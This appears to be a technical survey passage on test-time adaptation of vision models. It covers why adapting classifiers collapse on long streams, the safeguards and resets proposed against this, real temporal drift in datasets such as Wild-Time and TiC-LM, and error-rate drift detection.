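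Both studies are about frozen models. For adaptation, the relevant quantity is the gain over the frozen model, and the experiments by Döbler and colleagues allow a direct comparison. The table gives the reduction in error, in percentage points, on ImageNet-C, on ImageNet-R and on DomainNet-126, which consists of photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches. RMT is the version without source data:

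| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimated statistics | 13.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Tent | 19.4 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| CoTTA | 19.3 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| AdaContrast | 16.5 | 4.7 | 10.4 |
| RMT | 22.2 | 8.1 | 10.6 |

All five methods still help on uncorrupted images, but their gains on ImageNet-R are only about a quarter to a third of those on ImageNet-C. This is partly because the frozen model makes fewer errors on ImageNet-R (63.8% against 82.0%), but the methods also remove a smaller share of those errors. RMT removes 27% on ImageNet-C and 13% on ImageNet-R. The ranking, however, is the same on both sets except for Tent and CoTTA, which are practically tied. On DomainNet-126, AdaContrast moves from fourth place to second, but the network and its weights came from AdaContrast's own paper, which may have given it an advantage.

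Noise in re-estimated statistics cancels a small gain more easily than a large one. With a window of 8 images, re-estimated statistics still beat the frozen model by 7.4 points on ImageNet-C, but they were 0.9 points worse on ImageNet-R and 4.4 points worse on DomainNet-126. The estimates are equally noisy in all three cases, but only on ImageNet-C is the benefit large enough to outweigh the harm from noise.

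The corrupted sets are good evidence of what makes a method fail, though weak evidence of how much it will gain in real fog. When Alhuwaider and colleagues copied images within a batch, they changed nothing else, so they could attribute the rise in RoTTA's error to near-duplicates. In footage from a real car, the weather, the traffic and the mix of classes would have changed too.

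## Why adapting models get worse on long streams

A car may rely on its road classifier for years, but one ordinary pass through ImageNet-C takes only about 1,170 batches of 64 images. Problems that build up slowly may not show in so short a test. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* describes how they build up by splitting each update of the student's weights into two parts:

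$$\theta^s_n = \theta^s_{n-1} + d_n + e_n$$

Here $d_n$ is the step that correct labels would have produced, and $e_n$ is the error that wrong pseudo-labels add. The errors don't cancel out, because they depend on the weights. If the model labels grey cars in fog as road, each mistake pushes the weights in much the same direction, until the model mislabels silver cars as well.

### How a class can disappear

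The bounds for gradual self-training allow errors to grow at every step, but they don't predict when errors will grow. In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) derive a condition for this growth in a very simple model. Each input is a single number from one of two classes, whose normal distributions never change. The model estimates the mean and spread of each class, gives each input the label that fits it best, and then moves each class's estimates towards the inputs that received its label.

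To imitate a difficult stream, Hoang and colleagues corrupt some pseudo-labels, so that a share $\varepsilon_t$ of the inputs labelled 0 really belong to class 1. These inputs pull the estimated mean of class 0 towards $\mu_1$, the true mean of class 1. If $d_t$ is the expected distance between the two, then

$$d_t - d_{t-1} \le \alpha\,p_0\left(|\mu_0-\mu_1| - \frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\varepsilon_t}\right)$$

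where $\alpha$ is the update rate and $p_0$ is the true share of class 0. The estimate is certain to move closer to the wrong class whenever $\varepsilon_t > 1 - d_{t-1}/|\mu_0-\mu_1|$.

Suppose the true means of classes 0 and 1 are 0 and 2, and 10% of the inputs labelled 0 belong to class 1. The estimated mean of class 0 then moves to about 0.2 and stays there, which does little harm. Class 1 disappears only if the share of errors keeps rising. The feedback loop can cause this, because the decision boundary moves with the estimate and puts more of class 1 on the wrong side, until every input is labelled 0. In a simulation with 6,000 inputs, flipping 10% of the correct class-1 labels at each step was enough to cause this. Without the flips, the model stayed accurate.

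A deployed system can't use the condition as an alarm, because computing $\varepsilon_t$ requires true labels. The analysis also assumes the initial errors instead of deriving them from a shift in the data. But it suggests that classes close together are at greater risk, which matched what happened in a real network. After 20 passes through CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA labelled almost every animal as a deer and vehicles in general as airplanes.

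Here, "collapse" means any fall in accuracy below that of the frozen model, which is how Press and colleagues use it. Hoang and colleagues use it to mean that the model has stopped predicting a class.

### Streams of 7.5 million images

Press and colleagues built a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) to check whether methods that look stable in ordinary tests remain stable. Each image has two corruptions at once. The stream moves gradually between corruptions. For example, it goes from motion blur to Gaussian noise by lowering the blur or raising the noise a quarter of a severity level at a time, along a path that keeps the frozen model's accuracy near a chosen target. Three accuracy targets (34%, 17% and 2%), three speeds (1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images per step) and three orders of corruptions give 27 runs of 7.5 million images each. The images come from the 50,000 photographs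 used for ImageNet-C, so each photograph appears about 150 times per run, with varying crops and corruptions.

The averages that Press and colleagues report also cover two shorter streams, one made from ImageNet-C and one from a related set of corruptions that take the geometry of the scene into account. The table gives these averages next to those for CCC alone, as accuracy in per cent with a ResNet-50:

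| Method | All five benchmarks | The 27 CCC runs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 28.9 | 25.8 |
| Tent | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| CoTTA | 19.1 | 7.9 |
| EATA | 35.5 | 30.8 |
| Periodic reset (RDumb) | 37.9 | 32.6 |

RDumb minimises entropy with EATA's filters and resets the model to its source weights every 1,000 batches. It beat every more complex method in the comparison. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics also easily beat Tent and CoTTA.

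The length of the stream greatly affected accuracy. ETA, the version of EATA without the penalty, reached 43.8% accuracy on the 750,000-image ImageNet-C stream, with no sign of decline. On the longer CCC stream at medium difficulty, it averaged 1.1%.

The penalty did not protect every network. With a vision transformer on CCC at medium difficulty, EATA averaged 38.5% accuracy, below the frozen model's 42.0% and RDumb's 50.2%. Doubling the penalty reduced EATA's accuracy to 16.5%, although a strong penalty should hold the weights near their source values. Perhaps the penalty's gradient became so large that each step overshot those values. Press and colleagues also departed slightly from the original EATA by estimating each weight's importance from the first 2,000 images of the stream instead of from familiar images.

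A small model with two classes, one normalisation layer and one linear layer reproduced the pattern of early improvement followed by collapse. Under entropy minimisation, a model can become confident by relying on any direction in which the inputs are widely spread. With moderate noise at roughly right angles to the difference between the classes, the model found an accurate solution and stayed there. With stronger noise, it reached the accurate solution but then moved to one that relied on the noise and had low entropy and low accuracy. The weights also grew steadily, but in a real network this growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed.

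Maharana and colleagues summarise other analyses that look at gradients. LCoTTA (2025) finds that entropy minimisation can degenerate when gradients within a batch are highly correlated, because the updates then lie in only a few directions. MGP (2026) finds that gradients from confident mistakes leak into the directions that reliable predictions depend on.

Even Tent can run on a long stream without collapsing, as it did when Press and colleagues tested it on 100 million images from CIFAR-10-C. But *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* reports that Tent's accuracy averaged 20.1% over 20 passes through the same test set, against 56.5% for the frozen model. Maharana and colleagues say Tent's error can exceed 50% after ten rounds. Different learning rates might explain the conflicting results.

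### A slow teacher delays the errors

CoTTA's averaged teacher was meant to keep the student's errors out of the pseudo-labels. If $\beta$ is the share of its old weights that the teacher keeps at each step (CoTTA's $\alpha$), its weights after $n$ steps are

$$\theta^t_n = \beta^n\theta_0 + (1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{\,n-i}\,\theta^s_i$$

where $\theta_0$ are the source weights and $\theta^s_i$ the student's weights at step $i$. At the usual $\beta = 0.999$, the direct share of the source weights, $\beta^n$, is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* concludes that the teacher loses its anchor to the source.

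The shrinking share isn't the whole explanation, because the student also started from the source weights. If its weights at step $i$ are $\theta_0 + u_i$, the teacher's weights are

$$\theta^t_n = \theta_0 + (1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{\,n-i}\,u_i$$

The teacher is the source model plus an average of the student's past displacements from it. If those displacements point in different directions, the average stays small. If the student moves by the same amount in the same direction at every step, the teacher eventually moves as fast, 999 steps behind. Averaging therefore reduces random errors but only delays consistent ones, and an ordinary pass through ImageNet-C is only slightly longer than that delay.

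To test this, the paper stripped two methods down to their training losses and compared an averaged teacher with a fixed one, for which $\beta = 1$. The consistency loss is CoTTA's. The contrastive loss comes from AdaContrast and pulls together the features of differently altered versions of the same image. The figures are the student's accuracy in per cent:

| Loss | Teacher | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC |
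|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen model) | – | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Consistency | Averaged | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency | Fixed | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive | Averaged | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive | Fixed | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

The choice of teacher hardly matters on a single pass. Over 20 passes, the consistency loss falls well below the frozen model's with the averaged teacher but stays well above it with the fixed teacher.

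However, the fixed teacher and its student still re-estimate their normalisation statistics on each batch. In the same paper, re-estimating these statistics without any other adaptation gives 31.4% on the 20 passes and 27.3% on CCC, almost exactly the scores of the consistency loss with a fixed teacher. So in this experiment the fixed teacher prevented harm, but the student learned almost nothing useful from it. Training with the contrastive loss added about five points.

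### Conflicting reports of stability

The survey by Maharana and colleagues, published in July 2026, takes a more favourable view. It describes CoTTA, PETAL and RoTTA as stable over repeated rounds, and $\beta = 0.999$ as a robust default that prevents the teacher from collapsing. It credits the stability of CoTTA and PETAL to the restoration of source weights, and RoTTA's to its class-balanced memory. The fixed-teacher experiments covered these complete methods too. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with 20 passes through each set except CCC:

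| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | DomainNet-126 | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 56.5 | 18.0 | 54.7 | 16.8 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 79.1 | 31.4 | 54.4 | 27.3 |
| CoTTA, averaged teacher | 56.0 | 52.8 | 45.6 | 8.3 |
| CoTTA, fixed teacher | 68.3 | 35.4 | 56.0 | 26.3 |
| PETAL, averaged teacher | 56.3 | 36.8 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| PETAL, fixed teacher | 78.8 | 32.3 | 55.4 | 16.3 |
| RoTTA, averaged teacher | 82.3 | 13.2 | 50.3 | 1.1 |
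| RoTTA, fixed teacher | 79.7 | 32.9 | 56.6 | 21.7 |

The survey's description fits RoTTA on CIFAR-10-C and CoTTA on ImageNet-C, but all three methods fall below the frozen model on CCC. Stream length probably explains part of the disagreement. With the usual batches of 200, ten rounds of CIFAR-10-C take 7,500 updates. The 20 passes in the table took about 47,000, and CCC took 117,000.

The mix of classes also affects error. In the table's streams, classes arrive in random order. When Hoang and colleagues skewed the classes in each batch, RoTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 24.6% on the first pass to 70.3% on the twentieth. It overtook the frozen model's 43.5% on the seventh pass. On ImageNet-C, CoTTA's error was already 98.6% on the first pass. Maharana and colleagues acknowledge that large batches with well-mixed classes favour teacher–student methods.

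The evidence for road scenes is also mixed. The survey reports a score of 59.3 for CoTTA over ten rounds of the Swiss bad-weather images, against 56.7 for the frozen model. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* reports 50.9 for CoTTA and 58.4 for the frozen model on 20 repetitions of a simulated drive from day into night. CoTTA reached 61.5 with a learning rate a hundred times smaller. The default rate had been set for shorter streams, and without labels there is no direct way to tell during deployment that the rate is too high.

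### Resets on a schedule and on demand

RDumb loses little accuracy by resetting its model every 1,000 batches, because the model adapts again quickly. When entropy minimisation with EATA's filters was run on four types of corruption held out for tuning, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

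But if fog lasts for 10,000 batches, a model that resets every 1,000 has to relearn it ten times, with a drop in accuracy each time. It also can't learn anything that takes more than 1,000 batches. A suitable interval for one system is hard to carry over to another. For a car that processes one image at a time, 1,000 updates cover only 1,000 images, and Tent had gained nothing from gradient steps after 2,048 noisy images. Resets also don't guarantee an improvement on the frozen model. On the hardest CCC runs with a Swin transformer, RDumb reached 8.0% accuracy and the frozen model 9.3%.

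A system could instead reset only when something seems to be going wrong. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-Timescale Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, use label flips as the warning sign. Their method, ABR, runs the current model and the previous one on the same images and records where the predicted class differs, weighted by the model's confidence. It smooths this score over time and calls the result $LF_t$. If the lowest value so far, $LF_{\min}$, occurred at time $t_{\min}$, ABR resets the model when

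$$LF_t - LF_{\min} > b\,\sqrt{t-t_{\min}}$$

with $b = 0.000002$ in all experiments. (The paper states the condition as a slope, which is equivalent.) The reset is partial:

$$\theta_t = \lambda_t\,\theta_0 + (1-\lambda_t)\,\theta_{t-1}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{LF_t}{LF_t+LF_{\min}}$$

ABR averaged 40.2% on the five benchmarks, compared with 37.9% for RDumb. On CCC alone, ABR scored 35.9% and RDumb 32.6%. The timing of resets matters. In a test with another adaptation method, resetting at four randomly chosen times did no better than never resetting.

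As long as the flip scores are positive, $\lambda_t$ is at least one half, so each of ABR's partial resets removes at least half of what the model has learned, and five resets leave at most 3% of what it had learned before the first. Label flips can accompany either harmful or useful adaptation. A model that is correctly learning to recognise cars in fog changes many of its predictions, so ABR may reset it just as it starts to improve.

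### Anchors and outside teachers

PeTTA, the method that Hoang and colleagues propose, tries to pull the model back only when it has moved too far. For each class $y$, it compares the current average features $\hat\mu^y_t$ with those of the source model, $\mu^y_0$:

$$\gamma^y_t = 1 - \exp\!\left(-(\hat\mu^y_t-\mu^y_0)^\top(\Sigma^y_0)^{-1}(\hat\mu^y_t-\mu^y_0)\right)$$

where $\Sigma^y_0$ describes how much the features of that class vary in the source data. The average of $\gamma^y_t$ over the classes predicted in the batch, $\bar\gamma_t$, sets both the strength of the pull towards the source weights, $\lambda_t = \bar\gamma_t\lambda_0$, and the teacher's update rate, $\alpha_t = (1-\bar\gamma_t)\alpha_0$. A further loss keeps the student's predictions close to those of the source model.

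On CIFAR-10-C with skewed classes, PeTTA's error was 24.3% on the first pass and 23.0% on the twentieth. A fixed pull towards the source weights reduced the average error only from 42.6% to 42.0%. Keeping predictions close to the source model's reduced it to 25.4% by itself, and the complete method reached 22.8%.

The results on CCC are hard to reconcile. Hoang and colleagues report about 36% accuracy for PeTTA, 25% for periodic resets and 17% for the frozen model, but Press and colleagues measured 38.9% for periodic resets at what appears to be the same difficulty. Hoang and colleagues describe resetting the model every 1,000 images, not every 1,000 batches. If they did this, the model had only about 16 updates between resets, which would explain the low score. In the fixed-teacher study, PeTTA reached only 13.4% on CCC, below the frozen model's 16.8%. PeTTA's advantage over simple resets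 is therefore unproven, though it may well be more stable than RoTTA.

PeTTA also needs feature statistics from the source data, and its distance measure cannot distinguish a faulty model from a lasting change in the data. Suppose a new camera shifts the features of cars enough to make the exponent in the formula $-3$, so that $\gamma$ is 0.95 for cars. If the other classes shift as far, the teacher learns at 5% of its normal rate for as long as the camera is in use.

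CoDiRe looks for help outside the source model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Distillation for Continual Model Adaptation*, combine the predictions of the adapting model with those of a frozen CLIP, and train the adapting model on the result. CLIP's weight for an image is

$$\lambda = \frac{e^{c}}{e^{c}+e^{m}}$$

where $c$ and $m$ are the highest class probabilities from CLIP and from the adapting model. Maharana and colleagues present the frozen CLIP as a way round the feedback loop. But $c$ and $m$ lie between 0 and 1, so CLIP's weight always lies between 27% and 73%, and the adapting model's own errors still reach its pseudo-labels.

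Using CLIP as the only teacher would break the loop, but it works less well. On one pass through ImageNet-C with a vision transformer, CLIP alone was 35.9% accurate and the frozen source model 39.1%. Training on CLIP's predictions gave 48.3%, while CoDiRe reached 60.7%, compared with 58.7% for EATA and 54.9% for CoTTA. CoDiRe took 17.9 minutes and 8.2 GiB of memory, more than Tent (13.4 minutes and 6.6 GiB) but about half as much as CoTTA. These single-pass results are weak evidence about long streams. CLIP doesn't deteriorate or improve over time, so if a damaged sensor permanently produced severe noise, CLIP's accuracy would stay at the roughly 23% measured on such images.

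### The price of staying near the source

All these safeguards have the same problem. A model moves away from its source weights both when it adapts well to a lasting change and when it accumulates errors. Without labels, we can't tell these cases apart from the distance alone, so a rule that limits the distance limits useful adaptation as well as error accumulation.

CoTTA's random restoration shows the trade-off in numbers. Suppose the best weights for a new camera lie at a distance $D$ from the source, each update covers 1% of the remaining distance, and each weight then returns to its source value with probability $p$. The expected distance from the source, $d$, follows

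$$d \leftarrow (1-p)\big(d + 0.01\,(D-d)\big)$$

With $p = 1\%$, the model levels off at about half of $D$, however long the camera stays in use. With $p = 0.1\%$, it reaches 91% of $D$, but a consistent error that nothing else corrects can build up to 999 times its single-step size, compared with 99 times at $p = 1\%$.

Limiting how much a model adapts can greatly reduce its accuracy. On ImageNet-C, CoTTA's average accuracy rose from 36.8% on one pass to 52.8% over 20, so it kept improving long after an ordinary test would have ended. Some of this gain may come from seeing the same images again. RDumb, which repeatedly resets the model, rose only from 40.0% to 41.7%. Fixing CoTTA's teacher from the beginning reduced the average over 20 passes to 35.4%. Letting the teacher learn during the first pass and fixing it afterwards gave 45.0%, but on DomainNet-126 the same approach was 6.9 points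 worse than fixing the teacher throughout.

The best restoration rate also varies by test set. Over 20 passes, restoring 10% of the weights at each step gave CoTTA 73.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 29.0% on ImageNet-C. Restoring 0.01% gave 54.7% on CIFAR-10-C and 53.7% on ImageNet-C. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* used true labels to find the best rate for each of four test sets, which raised the average accuracy from 51.2% to 58.1%. Choosing the rate on ImageNet-C and applying it to all four gave an average of 51.6%.

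## How data drift in ordinary use

How closely a model should stay to its source weights depends on how far its data drift and whether they drift back. The evidence for this has to come from dated data, because artificially corrupted photographs can't show how real data change over time. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) assembled five such datasets, trained models on the earlier years of each and tested them on the later ones. One of their motivating examples is a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It worked remarkably well in 2008, but by 2013 its estimates were double the true number.

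The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for deaths in hospital, where it gives the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. Guessing would score 50% on that measure.

| Task | Period | Same years as training | Later years | Later years, trained in date order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook portraits | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| Land use from satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.3 |
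| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 62.2 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 63.4 |
| News category from headlines | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.6 |
| Subject category from preprint titles | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.3 |

The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores.

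Ordinary training pools all the earlier years. The last column shows results for models trained on those years in date order, which gave the most recent labels the most influence. Compared with pooling, this improved results by 4.4 points on preprint titles and worsened them by 9.8 points on satellite images. On the other four tasks, the difference was about the same as the variation between training runs, or smaller. On preprint titles, training in date order helped more than using a larger pretrained model. Replacing DistilBERT, a compressed language model, with the full-sized BERT raised accuracy from 45.9% to 47.5%, while training DistilBERT in date order raised it to 50.3%.

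None of the 13 methods in the comparison updates a model on the test inputs. The results therefore measure how much performance a frozen model loses under drift. They don't show how much of that loss test-time adaptation could recover.

### What the drift consists of

Real drift often combines several kinds of shift. In preprint titles, the phrase "neural network attack" was once typical of computer security and later became more common in machine learning. This is concept shift, because the same phrase now indicates a different category. The number of papers in each field also changed over those years, which is label shift. In satellite images, towns spread over farmland. In *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024) contrast this kind of change in the scene itself with artificial noise, which hides part of a scene that stays the same. Yao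 and colleagues did not separate covariate shift from concept shift in their data, so a developer can't tell from their scores which correction would have helped.

Neighbouring inputs resemble each other, most obviously in video. Swinnen and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Remembering by Reconstructing*, recorded a long walk through five environments with camera glasses and tested a model that adjusts itself along the way. Adjusting every frame or two brought no clear gain over adjusting every 16 frames. Learning from the current frame alone worked well, while a memory of more than 32 frames made the results worse, presumably because the older frames showed a different place.

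Seasonal changes in the inputs can have little effect on a model's accuracy. Yao and colleagues trained a model to predict rainfall levels from weather measurements between October and April, then tested it on data from May to August. It was 46.1% accurate, against 47.6% for a model trained on a mixture of all the months. The satellite data can't show seasonal effects because their domains are whole years.

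Drift can also partly reverse. Models trained on yearbook portraits from before 1970 did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, perhaps because some of the features the models relied on had come back.

Other changes are sudden. Yao and colleagues also predicted how strongly drugs bind to proteins, training on data from 2013–2016 and testing on data from 2017–2020. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.36, compared with 0.72 when the training data covered all the years, and the drop came abruptly in 2017. New proteins and new classes of compounds enter such databases over time, but Yao and colleagues found no good way to identify what caused sudden shifts, including some in the datasets they kept.

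Moving a camera changes the data suddenly, and the cause is known. In another experiment by Swinnen and Tuytelaars, a model that recognised human actions with 73.9% accuracy in one room averaged 64.5% across eight new viewpoints and locations. A change in policy can have the same effect. In October 2015, US hospitals switched from the ICD-9 system of diagnosis codes to ICD-10, so a model that used ICD-9 codes as input would have received unfamiliar codes overnight. The hospital records in *Wild-Time* span that date, but to protect patients they give admission dates only in three-year blocks, which would blur any sudden change.

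### Eleven years of web text

Language models have an advantage over road classifiers because their data come with labels. The next word on a new web page is the label for the words before it, so developers can update a model on recent text without pseudo-labels.

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) compares continual updating with retraining on 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. In continual updating, a model with three billion parameters trains on 110 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the first snapshot, then on the remaining snapshots in order, with the same budget for each. In retraining, a new model is trained from scratch roughly every two years, seven in all, on all the data available by then.

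Training only on the newest snapshot gave good predictions for that month, but the model forgot much of the older web within a few years. The most effective remedy was replay, which mixes old data into each update. If the budget for month $t$ is $B$ tokens, a share $\alpha$ comes from the new snapshot and each of the $t-1$ earlier ones contributes

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)B}{t-1}$$

With 440 billion tokens in total, $B$ is about 2.9 billion. At $\alpha = 1/2$, about 1.5 billion of these tokens are new, and by the last month each earlier snapshot supplies about 13 million. Setting $\alpha = 1/t$, which treats all months equally, left less than 1% of the last month's budget for new text, and predictions for current pages were much worse.

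Li and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The updated model nearly matched the retrained series with 2.6 times less compute when half the budget went to replay and the learning rate started lower each month. Penalties that keep the model near its previous weights or outputs, including the Fisher-information penalty that EATA also uses, did not prevent enough forgetting.

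No single amount of replay is best for every subject. Replay made predictions worse for Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, and for the documentation of PyTorch, a fast-changing software library. It improved them for mathematics and for NumPy, a more stable library. The same archive thus contains both subjects that drift fast and subjects that change little for long periods.

The benchmark follows TiC-CLIP, which Garg and colleagues published in 2024 for models that match images with captions. The best learning-rate schedule in TiC-CLIP returned to the same maximum in every round, but for the language models, lowering the maximum over time reduced forgetting. Li and colleagues chose their settings using only the first ten months of data, as a real developer would have to.

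### Adapting to real change without labels

Most streams of images have no such built-in labels. STAD, the method of Schirmer and colleagues, adapts only the last layer of a network, which it treats as a set of prototypes, one for each class. If $w_{t,k}$ is the prototype of class $k$ at time $t$, scaled to length 1, the method assumes that

$$p(w_{t,k} \mid w_{t-1,k}) \propto \exp\!\left(\kappa\, w_{t-1,k}^\top w_{t,k}\right)$$

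so a large $\kappa$ means that prototypes rarely move far. For each batch, STAD does the following:

1. Estimate which class each feature vector belongs to, and how common each class is.
2. Move each prototype towards the vectors assigned to it, as far as the assumption about slow movement allows.
3. Predict with the new prototypes as the weights of the last layer.

Schirmer and colleagues report lasting gains on real shifts over time, especially with small batches and changing class frequencies. Their method, STAD, depends on classes staying in separate clusters and on a bounded distance between consecutive distributions. If a sudden shift moved one class's cluster next to another class's prototype, STAD could track the wrong cluster, much as self-training does when two clusters rotate by 120 degrees in a single step.

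Cui, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BayesTTA*, make a similar assumption for CLIP. Their method models the features of each class as a Gaussian distribution, updates its mean and covariance with every batch, and combines the resulting predictions with CLIP's own to form pseudo-labels. Two of their four test streams contain real change, in satellite images and yearbook portraits. The other two are artificial. One rotates handwritten digits from 0 to 80 degrees in steps of 10, and the other changes the lighting of small photographs in seven steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two versions of CLIP, the larger of which uses the vision transformer ViT-B/16:

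| Stream | Shift | ResNet-50, frozen | ResNet-50, BayesTTA | ViT-B/16, frozen | ViT-B/16, BayesTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Real | 12.3 | 15.4 | 20.2 | 23.6 |
| Yearbook portraits | Real | 90.6 | 91.7 | 95.8 | 96.3 |
| Rotated digits | Made | 27.8 | 75.1 | 26.9 | 70.7 |
| Changed lighting | Made | 60.4 | 81.6 | 85.7 | 93.7 |

BayesTTA gained between 0.5 and 3.5 points on the real shifts and between 8 and 47 on the artificial ones. Older methods did much worse. Without resets, Tent and CoTTA both fell below 4% accuracy on the satellite images with either network. But with the vision transformer, Tent matched the frozen model on the portraits and gained four points on the changed lighting.

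On both real streams, replacing the ResNet-50 with the frozen vision transformer would have helped more than adapting it. Cui and colleagues don't compare their method with training on labels, but the *Wild-Time* scores allow a rough comparison. A network trained on labelled satellite images up to 2015 was 54.1% accurate on images from 2016 and 2017, while BayesTTA with the larger network reached 26.2% in 2016 and 22.5% in 2017. On the portraits, frozen CLIP did better than the trained network. It averaged 95.8% over all the years, while the network trained on portraits from before 1970 reached 79.5% on later ones. The test images differ between the two studies, though probably not by enough to explain these gaps.

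The satellite results also show that a frozen model doesn't necessarily get worse over time. The larger CLIP's accuracy rose from 14.8% on images from 2002 to 22.3% on images from 2017. A method with a good average can still do poorly in a single year. BayesTTA's lead over this frozen CLIP model shrank from 3.2 points in 2016 to 0.2 in 2017, and WATT, the next best method, went from 1.4 points ahead of it to 1.3 behind.

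### Real weather and a continuous walk

For road scenes, the usual test starts with a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of ordinary street images, and adapts it to the Swiss images of bad weather. The score is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class $c$, it compares the pixels the network correctly assigns to the class ($TP_c$) with those it wrongly includes ($FP_c$) and those it misses ($FN_c$), then averages over the $C$ classes:

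$$\text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FP_c+FN_c}$$

Suppose an image has 100 pedestrian pixels, and the network labels 80 pixels as pedestrian, 60 of them correctly. The score for pedestrians is $60/(60+20+40)$, or 50%. Every class counts equally, so a network can't make up for missing pedestrians by getting the road right.

Maharana and colleagues give these scores for ten rounds through the four conditions:

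| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 69.2 | 40.3 | 59.8 | 57.5 | 56.7 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 68.5 | 38.2 | 58.5 | 55.8 | 55.3 |
| Tent | 67.8 | 37.5 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| CoTTA | 71.5 | 42.8 | 62.5 | 60.2 | 59.3 |
| Hybrid-TTA | 74.2 | 45.5 | 66.0 | 63.2 | 62.2 |

Tent scores lower than the frozen model in every condition, which Maharana and colleagues attribute to the network's layer normalisation. Hybrid-TTA, from 2025, chooses how to fine-tune the network based on the test image and is about 20 times faster than comparable methods. It scores 5.5 points higher than the frozen model on average, but its score at night is still nearly 24 points below the frozen model's score in fog.

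These figures may be inaccurate, since the same survey's scores for artificial corruptions don't always match those in the original papers. The images show real weather, but their order is artificial. They run through fog, night, rain and snow, then repeat that sequence nine times, which wouldn't happen on a real drive. The table also leaves out networks trained on labelled bad-weather images and larger pretrained networks, either of which might be a better choice for a car maker.

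The campus walk is closer to a natural stream. It passes through all five environments in one recording, with gradual transitions between them. Swinnen and Tuytelaars first train a general network on about 540,000 labelled images, then use labelled video from each environment to train a separate low-rank adapter of the kind that adds $UDx$ to a layer's output. The network has two tasks: to label the pixels, and to reconstruct parts of the image that have been hidden from it. During the walk, only the second task provides a training signal:

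1. Hide random patches of recent frames and reconstruct them.
2. Change the weights of the five adapters by one gradient step so that the reconstruction improves.
3. Use the new weights, sharpened in favour of the largest, to label the next frames.

An adapter trained in the garage reconstructs the garage better than an outdoor scene, so the reconstruction error indicates where the camera is. The results are Dice scores, which are $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$ for each class. The pedestrian example above, with an IoU of 50%, would have a Dice score of 67%, so these results aren't comparable with mIoU.

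| Model | Dice score on the walk |
|---|---|
| General network, no adapters | 0.302 |
| Plain average of the five adapters | 0.410 |
| Adapters weighted during the walk | 0.458 |
| Correct adapter always chosen | 0.475 |
| One network trained on all environments together | 0.450 |

Most of the gain over the general network comes from the labelled videos. Averaging the adapters, with no adjustment during the walk, gives 0.108 of the total gain of 0.156. The weighted adapters perform about as well as the jointly trained network, given the variation between runs, but joint training was clearly better on the action-recognition task, at 74.7% against 69.9%.

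The scores for the walk leave out stretches between the five environments, where no adapter fits and a deployed model would have to handle something new. The labels also came from another model, SAM3, so a high score means agreement with SAM3, even where SAM3 is wrong.

### How operators notice drift

The most direct way to detect harmful drift is to watch the error rate. Gunasekara and colleagues describe DDM, a method from 2004 that classes the error as under control, worth a warning or out of control. After $i$ predictions with an error rate of $p_i$, the uncertainty of that rate is $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. The standard procedure is:

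1. Predict, wait for the correct label, and update $p_i$ and $s_i$.
2. Remember the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the time when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest.
3. If $p_i + s_i$ reaches $p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$, issue a warning and start saving new examples.
4. If it reaches $p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$, declare a drift, train a new model on the saved examples, and start counting again.

Suppose DDM is monitoring a classifier that has made 100 errors in 1,000 predictions, and the error rate then jumps from 10% to 30%. On average, DDM gives a warning after about 50 more predictions and an alarm after about 100. If the classifier had made 10,000 predictions at the 10% error rate before the jump, the alarm would take about 300 predictions. DDM reacts more slowly after a long stable period because it averages the new errors with the earlier results.

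Waiting for labels can delay an alarm more than the detector does. A hospital can't know whether a patient will return within 15 days until the patient returns or the 15 days are over, so an alarm based on readmissions may come about two weeks late even with a perfect detector. A road classifier in ordinary use may never get labels.

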